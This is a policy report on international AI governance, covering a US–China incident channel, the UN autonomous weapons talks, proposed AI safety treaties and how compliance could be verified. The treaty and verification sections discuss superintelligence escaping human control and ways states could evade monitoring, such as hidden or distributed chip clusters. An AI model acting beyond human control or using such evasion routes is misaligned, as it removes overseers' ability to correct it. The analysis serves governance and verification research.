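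The Obama administration used the nuclear centres' link on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. By then, Russian agents had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. Russia's reply to the warning was noncommittal. American officials saw no major cyber attack on the vote itself a week later, but nobody outside the Russian government can tell whether the warning had anything to do with that.

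The two records suggest that a hotline is most useful when both governments want to avoid a crisis and lack information. It helps much less when one of them is causing the problem on purpose. A US–China line would therefore help more with a runaway AI agent than with AI-assisted spying. The same limit applies to the UN's directory of cyber contact points.

A less famous precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren use it as a model for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Unlike the Geneva AI dialogue, they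 later resumed, in April 2024.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Easy first steps toward making the channel work in practice would be to name the two offices that will run it and to send a monthly test message. Neither step would require them to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

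## Do the United Nations weapons talks limit military AI?

The United Nations weapons talks have not yet limited military AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text that may or may not be binding. Until then, armies that use AI have to follow the same laws of war as other armies. The talks deal only with weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. Most other military uses of AI fall outside them, including state cyber operations and software that suggests targets for an officer to approve.

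### What do the laws of war already require?

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies to any weapon used in an armed conflict. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as checking the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be a school. The law also bans attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

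A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. AI makes these reviews harder because an update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

The main legal dispute is about responsibility. Humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Suppose an autonomous drone mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank. The commander who launched it may not have intended or foreseen the attack, so it would be hard to convict anyone of a war crime, although the state could still be liable. The chair of the Geneva talks told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that some governments want new rules to close this gap, while others doubt it exists.

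### A framework with separate protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty of 1980 with 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. Nearly all its rules on particular weapons are in five protocols. One of these banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had put them into wide use. States adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, in 2003.

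CCW parties decide by consensus, which has made the convention attractive to the major military powers and very slow.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally to discuss these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal group of governmental experts, open to all the parties, then took over. In 2023 the parties asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so governments that disagreed about the goal could still work on the same draft. The group met for 30 days over three years under Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

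### Ban some systems, regulate the rest

The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that whether a system is covered depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that hunts for any tank in an area would count, but apparently not one sent against a particular group of tanks that officers had already identified.

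France described the report's approach as a combination of prohibitions and regulations. The July 2026 draft, for example, would have banned any autonomous weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. A drone released over a city for days to attack anything shaped like a truck would probably have been banned. The draft would have allowed other systems, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, under conditions that included human judgement and control, testing in realistic and changing environments, and adequate predictability.

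The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, supported that draft but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat where such weapons would not risk serious violations, for example against soldiers trying to surrender. The second addition would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it may be an ordinary civilian bus again by the time the weapon strikes.

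The group accepted neither addition, and the final report was weaker than the draft. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control. France said several subjects needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

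The remaining bans may add little to existing law. Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraphs using "must" only reflect obligations states already have. If that reading is right, the report mostly forbids weapons whose use is already illegal. The report's definition is more of an achievement, since the American delegate said agreement on one had "long eluded us".

### How much human control is enough?

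Nearly all governments in the talks accept that humans should control these weapons. They disagree about how directly, and at what point.

In den Bosch asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. For example, an officer might send a drone to destroy radar stations within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. She would set the target type, area and time limit, but nobody would look at the radar before the drone struck. Those limits may be enough if the law allows control to be exercised beforehand, but not if it always requires direct control or oversight during the attack.

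The choice of adjective for human control reflects the same dispute. The ICRC and many campaigners call for "meaningful human control". The experts' draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegates said the final version refers simply to control and human judgement. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control. Türkiye says the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control.

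Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out some defences against missiles, which may leave only seconds to react. But if each army defines control for itself, other states have no standard for criticising it. Limits on the type of target and on the area and duration of an attack would be more workable, and would still give investigators something to check. The loss of practical guidance therefore matters more than the missing adjective.

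### What did the review conference decide?

The parties had to choose the next step at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva, on 16–21 November 2026. Most governments wanted negotiations. On 29 October a General Assembly committee had called for them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

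That vote overstates support for binding rules, because the resolution referred only to "an instrument". During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That headline also slightly overstates support, because JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

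| Plan | Meetings | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days in 2027 | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, as committee chair | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| Adopted by the conference | 2027 and 2028 | An "instrument"; legal status undecided |

Russia held up the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, which it has also fought over in the UN's cyber talks. At the end of the week it refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

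Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It had told a preparatory meeting in September that they could even reduce harm in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms. At the September meeting, India had asked for more time to deliberate, while Britain and China had each called for a new mandate without committing to a treaty. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept less.

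The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The new mandate is slightly stronger than the old one because the experts now have to write an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. But Russia and the United States can still block the text, and then its adoption as a protocol. A binding protocol by 2028 is therefore unlikely unless one of them changes its policy and the other decides not to be the only one blocking it.

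### Could willing states negotiate elsewhere?

States have twice negotiated a stronger treaty outside the CCW. In May 1996 its parties agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban on antipersonnel mines to negotiate one separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, so Norway started its own process. That process produced a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

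Both groups finished their treaties within about 18 months, because governments opposed to a ban could not block it. The treaties also had practical effects. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Even the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using antipersonnel mines, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

The drawback is that the largest military powers (the United States, Russia, China and India) have not joined either treaty. Russia has used both kinds of weapon in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the landmine treaty because they felt vulnerable to Russia, which had never joined it.

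The General Assembly offers another way around the veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, but the Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly has already held its own consultations on autonomous weapons, so it would have earlier work to build on.

Panama has suggested a compromise under Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so a single state might still be able to veto it.

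Support for leaving the CCW is also weaker than support for a treaty. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them elsewhere, and India and South Korea also oppose splitting the work between forums. Their objection is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for landmines. A mine is easy to recognise, but a software update could turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, so a treaty without the main manufacturers would leave its members unsure which weapons they faced were autonomous. Such a treaty could still set a standard that other states adopt later. For now, a credible threat to leave may be the majority's best way to get a protocol within the CCW.

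### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Some non-binding declarations cover a wider range of military AI than the CCW talks. The United States launched one such political declaration in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. These countries agreed to use military AI in line with international law, test it thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

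A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support from the two most important countries, the United States and China, as military AI has become more capable. Both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the more detailed text from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration. The United States and China were not among them.

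These declarations matter partly because the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The best-known statement on AI and nuclear weapons is the one on human control that Presidents Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024. It is one sentence in each government's account of the meeting. It does not bind either country, and neither has offered the other a way to check compliance. It was still a notable step for China, which had avoided discussing its nuclear forces with the United States.

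The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in 2022, to maintain human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a president could make the final decision personally but rely on an AI system's false report of an attack. The Lima statement does not clearly cover that case. The United States put similar language in the first version of its 2023 declaration on military AI, then removed it before other countries endorsed the text.

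False alarms were a danger before modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and correctly told his superiors it was a malfunction. An officer in his position today would need enough time and independent information to question the warning, and no agreement between the nuclear powers guarantees either.

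## What would a binding AI safety treaty oblige states to do?

A binding AI safety treaty would oblige states to control how companies, and perhaps their own agencies, train the most capable AI models. Some proposals would have governments license and inspect this training, and the strictest would have them stop most of it. Every version depends on domestic law to control companies, because a treaty binds only states. Researchers and campaigners wrote all the detailed proposals, and governments are not negotiating any of them.

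*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete draft treaty, with 15 articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group known for warning that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Their draft would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The White House uses the term much more broadly.

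Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a milder, "conditional" treaty that would let companies keep developing large models unless government testers found the risk unacceptable. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch campaign group. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would have an international body certify countries instead of companies, and shut uncertified countries out of much of the trade in AI.

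### How does a training compute threshold work?

A treaty needs a rule for deciding which models it covers, preferably before anyone has built them. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so most proposals use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the specialised chips that supply it are easier to track than research ideas.

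A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP.

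Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. China's DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Scholefield and colleagues collected the thresholds in several other proposals, including treaties proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil and by Tolga Bilge, and a plan by the campaign group PauseAI. The table compares the 100-billion-parameter model with these thresholds and two domestic rules.

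| Proposal or rule | Threshold in FLOP | The example model (6 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | 6,000 times over |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | 60 times over; only a joint international laboratory could train it |
| MIRI draft | 10²² for approval, 10²⁴ for a ban | Banned; 6 times over the higher limit |
| Certification scheme | 10²⁴ | 6 times over; needs a licence |
| PauseAI's plan | 10²⁵ | Under, but its other criteria might cover the model |
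| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Under; the law does not presume that it poses systemic risk |
| President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked | 10²⁶ | Under; no duty to report |
| Conditional treaty | Left to government testers | Unknown |

The compute thresholds in the proposed treaties differ by a factor of 10,000, mostly because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so a treaty could not recall them. The MIRI draft would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP.

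The example model could be trained without an enormous data centre. Under the MIRI paper's assumptions, training would take about 12 years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but three months on nearly 800. The larger set of chips would have cost roughly $24 million in 2025.

Compute is only a rough measure of danger. It does not account for the quality of the training data, and researchers disagree about whether to count fine-tuning or the computing a model uses to answer questions. Scholefield and colleagues reasonably treat the threshold as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer inspection. The MIRI draft relies on the number more heavily, because it bans training above the higher limit unless officials grant an exception.

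### What each proposal requires

| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Certification scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some research | Development that testers find too risky | Trade in AI and chips with uncertified countries |
| License | Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | No licence, but audits during development | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Register or report | Chips, chip transfers and training runs | Cloud customers' use of compute; hardware sales | A chip register is optional |
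| Open to inspection | Data centres, chip factories and suspected sites | Models, developers and data centres | The national system of regulation |
| Punish at home | Banned training and research | Each state decides how | Breaches of national rules |
| Who decides | The United States and China | Government testing institutes | A new International AI Organization |
| After a breach | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Not specified | Loss of certificate and market access |
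| After withdrawal | Loss of large chip clusters | Not specified | Loss of certificate and market access |

### The MIRI draft: stop first

The MIRI draft would prohibit each party from developing or deploying superintelligence and require it to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. Most of the articles restrict steps that might lead to superintelligence, because nobody knows which step would produce it.

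A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The government would have to report the run in advance and give officials supervised access to the code and data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and larger ones would be banned. Officials could make exceptions, even to the ban, for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

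Each party would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect small companies and some universities but very few hobbyists. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models, under continuous monitoring.

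The duties on research are more unusual. Parties would have to prohibit work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this secrecy is constitutional. A similar rule for computer science would affect far more people, although Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

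An Executive Council would run the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds and could impose urgent changes for 30 days. The council could also amend the treaty, and its amendments would bind the other parties, including smaller countries, without their consent. Normally, an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

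A party accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours, or demand that the party give up hardware. But the council needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself.

Article XII of the draft addresses that problem by letting a party take "Protective Actions" without the council's prior approval when there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. They could be aimed at a country that never joined the treaty, and other parties promise not to retaliate.

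This part of the draft has the weakest legal basis. A treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter's limits on force would override the draft. Scher and colleagues rely on the Charter's exception for self-defence, but many governments reject any right to strike before an attack is imminent, and training a model is far from an armed attack.

A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms control treaties. It would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, which a government that distrusted its partners enough to leave would be unlikely to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for this requirement.

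### The conditional treaty: test, then pause if necessary

Under the conditional treaty, government testing institutes would set the threshold and examine models above it. Testers would work during development and have access to the model's internals, instead of only asking it questions as a customer would. Accredited private auditors would check whether the developer protected the model from theft and managed its risks properly. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute they used. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too.

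If the testers found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development paused. This obligation depends heavily on tests that are still immature. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe, and small changes in a question's wording can alter the result. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge also does not prove that a model is dangerous, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

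Scholefield and colleagues do not make clear what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. They write that testers "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but they require a pause only if testers determine that it does pose one. Testers could be unable to reach either conclusion about many frontier models, so negotiators would need to settle this before almost anything else. Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe, as in other high-risk industries, but concede that nobody yet knows how to prove this fully.

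National institutes would also have to accept one another's results, because a government might not let foreigners examine its companies' most sensitive models. The United States would then rely on a Chinese institute's judgement of a Chinese model, and vice versa. An international body could do the inspections instead, which Scholefield and colleagues think might reduce suspicion.

Their treaty is a list of provisions, with no rules on breach or withdrawal. If negotiators left these gaps, the general law of treaties would apply. A serious breach could entitle other parties to suspend the treaty. A party could withdraw only if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw, and it would generally have to give 12 months' notice.

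### The certification scheme: use trade as the penalty

Under the certification scheme, a state would adopt AI rules that met agreed minimum standards and would set up a regulator to enforce them. The International AI Organization would check whether the national system worked. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

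If a country lost its certificate because it stopped enforcing its licensing rules, its companies could no longer sell AI products freely in certified countries, and its data centres might be unable to buy new chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification, so a government that kept trading with the offender could lose its own certificate. All the members would therefore not need to make a new decision each time the bans had to be enforced.

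They borrow this approach from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how countries oversee air safety. Scholefield and colleagues also offer some wider evidence for using trade, citing 2022 research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and included enforcement.

The scheme would probably work best against countries that need foreign chips and customers. Banning every product made with American or Chinese AI would be much harder, and a government that tried might hurt its own economy more. The scheme also excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules should come first because military arms control would be slower. But a state could then train a dangerous model in a military programme without losing its certificate.

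### Could an AI agency copy the nuclear one?

PauseAI, Bilge, and Miotti and Wasil propose new international bodies to oversee AI. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A UN conference approved its statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its role. The agency checks that states without nuclear weapons use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and it monitors more than 700 declared facilities. It can report violations to the UN Security Council but has no power to punish them.

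The idea still has prominent supporters, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have already managed.

The comparison with nuclear arms control works well for materials, since advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and come from few suppliers. It works much less well for politics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and places the main inspection duties on everyone else. An AI treaty would have to start by restraining the two leading countries, and either could veto any response by the Security Council.

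The US–Soviet missile treaties, under which each side inspected the other, are therefore a closer precedent. Scher and colleagues draw heavily on these treaties. They also compare their Executive Council to the nuclear agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and their council would start with two.

Inspectors could learn how a frontier model works and take that knowledge home. This risk is a main reason Trager and colleagues would leave contact with companies to national regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes four possible kinds of international body, including a governance agency and a body through which countries would develop frontier AI together.

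Bilge, for example, would let a joint laboratory train models between 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but would ban training larger ones. The conditional treaty would not exempt such a laboratory. That seems right, because international ownership does not make a model safer.

### Red lines and the proposals of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The OECD's AI policy website reports that more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state, and more than 50 organisations signed the appeal when it launched in September 2025. It asks for a political agreement, which could fall short of a treaty, and leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be.

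A red line could ban a use or a type of behaviour regardless of the model's size. Parties might have to outlaw AI systems that help design biological weapons, for instance. Such a rule is easier to explain to voters than a limit in FLOP and would not become outdated as algorithms improved. But officials may not discover that a model can cross the line until after it has been trained. Governments have less than four weeks to meet the appeal's deadline and will almost certainly miss it.

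Some newer proposals go further and would ban superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues against waiting for another warning shot. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would impose a ban under national law. A national ban could create the domestic penalties that a treaty would need, but it would not restrain developers abroad.

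OpenAI has proposed limits that companies would agree among themselves. On 30 November its leaders called for a changing cap on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new capability threshold. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. An industry standard would be quicker to agree than a treaty, but it would create no duty for any state, and a company could abandon it under commercial pressure.

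### Would rivals cheat?

The case for a treaty rests largely on competition. A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and models built elsewhere can still harm it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a third country might take a couple of years to catch up.

The same competition gives everyone a reason to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that any treaty would be vulnerable to cheating, because whoever first built a well-behaved superintelligence could gain a tremendous advantage. He suggests a public agreement to punish cheaters with penalties larger than their gains, which might also guide a future superintelligence in remedying violations. That guidance is hard to rely on, because an AI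 loyal to the cheater would have no reason to carry out the punishment, and one loyal to nobody might ignore the agreement.

Scher and colleagues have a stronger reply. They propose extensive monitoring of chips, and argue that states would gain nothing by cheating because nobody could control the resulting superintelligence. The second point persuades only governments that already believe a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If Chinese or American leaders thought they could control one, they would think the benefits justified cheating. Agreement on the danger may therefore matter more to a treaty's survival than the exact penalties.

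### Would the thresholds last?

Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The MIRI paper uses an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. A model as capable as the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP example would then need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and about 0.7 × 10²⁴ after two, which is below the threshold for MIRI's ban. After six years, it would also fall below the 10²² FLOP threshold for approval. A single breakthrough could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

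Most of the proposals address this by revising the thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise them, while other researchers recommend a review every couple of months. But revision has limits, because as the threshold falls, inspectors have to find ever smaller groups of chips, until the rules cover ordinary computers.

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because a cap on compute alone would gradually stop working. But restricting research has serious drawbacks, and governments would find it much harder to detect a few people with a new idea than a large data centre.

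A newer problem is that the MIRI draft concentrates on training, partly because models in August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. AI systems now do a growing share of that research at the leading companies. Scher and colleagues recognised that once models could speed up research substantially, a treaty would have to control their use too, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Negotiators starting today would probably need those controls from the beginning.

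### What would the world give up, and who would be in charge?

A long halt could delay new medicines and other benefits of more capable AI. It would also impose costs on industry and financial markets, and the United States would give up its lead. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks, arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. They would keep existing models available and allow specialised work such as drug discovery.

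Whether that trade-off is justified depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that. The conditional treaty would stop only the models that testers found too dangerous, so states would give up less if most models proved safe, but they would have less protection if the tests missed something. Supporters of a halt add that societies cannot always adapt in time. For example, new AI tools might let attackers break into hospitals and power grids before anyone had secured them.

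Critics also fear that a treaty would concentrate power. The MIRI draft would give two governments control over most advanced chips and let them question researchers around the world. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards.

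That reply is fair, but it does not explain why only the United States and China should have a vote at the start. Trager and colleagues would put countries without frontier AI companies on the governing board, along with technical experts and civil society. This would probably make decisions slower but easier for the rest of the world to accept.

### Which governments would support one?

No major AI power publicly supports a treaty like MIRI's. The United States opposes global governance of AI, and Russia wants each state to set its own controls. China and France favour international rules, but China has not offered binding limits on its own developers and France has not endorsed a compute threshold.

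Campaigners had hoped for more from the UN meetings in September 2026. In *Statement*, issued on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions. Calls for pacing do not yet amount to support for a treaty. Former leaders' signatures on the red lines appeal do not show that their countries support one either, because former leaders no longer speak for their countries.

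Taiwan would present a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States.

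Some researchers conclude that governments should stop pursuing a treaty for now and strengthen the existing voluntary agreements. This is more realistic in the short term, but anyone can leave a voluntary agreement when competition intensifies, and OpenAI's proposed standard has the same weakness.

The MIRI paper outlines a gradual route in which the United States and China would start with joint declarations and secure communication channels, then exchange confidential lists of their largest data centres and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits would come only later. The incident channel that the two countries agreed in September to set up fits the early steps. Advance notice of training runs would be a much larger concession, and neither government mentions it in its account of the September deal.

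## How could compliance with an AI treaty be checked?

Governments could already check compliance with parts of an AI treaty. They could track new AI chips from the factory, spot most very large data centres by satellite and inspect the sites that states declare. They could not yet confirm what a foreign company's chips were computing without putting the company's secrets at risk, and they would probably miss a small hidden cluster. How much that matters depends on the treaty's limit on training compute.

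### What would a verifier need to know?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations. Each company or government would report its large clusters of AI chips and what it used them for. A verifier would then have to establish four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- That work followed the rules, for example because the developer tested the model as required.
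- The declared chips did nothing else on the side.
- Nobody has a hidden cluster somewhere else.

A cheat will choose whichever check is weakest. Excellent inspections of declared sites would therefore achieve little if nobody could find the undeclared ones.

### How small a cluster would inspectors have to watch?

The MIRI draft would make states register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so assume 40% use:

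16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

In 30 days, the 16 chips perform roughly 1.7 × 10²² operations. At that rate, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the draft's ban begins. Scher and colleagues assume higher speeds, which imply about two years.

| H100 chips | Power before cooling | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 18 days | 5 years |
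| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 42 minutes | 3 days |

The 16-chip limit serves its main purpose of making banned training very slow on unregistered chips. It is much less effective at enforcing the draft's lower threshold of 10²² operations, above which a developer needs approval, because 16 chips would pass it in less than three weeks.

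About 80 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a verifier enforcing a ban at that level would have to find clusters far smaller than a typical data centre. A higher limit is much easier to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. Even 10,000 H100s would take about eight years to reach that limit.

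Developers can also spread training over many small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) finds that this makes the 16-chip threshold less effective and proposes limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### The main methods

| Method | Does it work today? | What would it miss? | What could it expose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | Largely, for new chips | Older and smuggled chips | Who owns how much computing power |
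| Satellite images | Down to about 10,000 chips | Smaller or disguised sites | Little that rivals cannot already see |
| Electricity records | Partly | Small sites, and sites with their own generators | When a site is busy |
| Inspections of data centres | Yes, for counting chips or confirming a shutdown | Undeclared sites | Models, code and data |
| Security features on chips | Not against a determined state | Work on a compromised chip | Little if secure, a great deal if not |
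| Devices beside chips | Only in early tests | Small amounts of hidden work | Data traffic, or clues to it |
| Reporting by staff | Yes | Small, loyal teams | Anything an employee knows |

### Chip registers and supply-chain records

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Officials could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, they could halt production.

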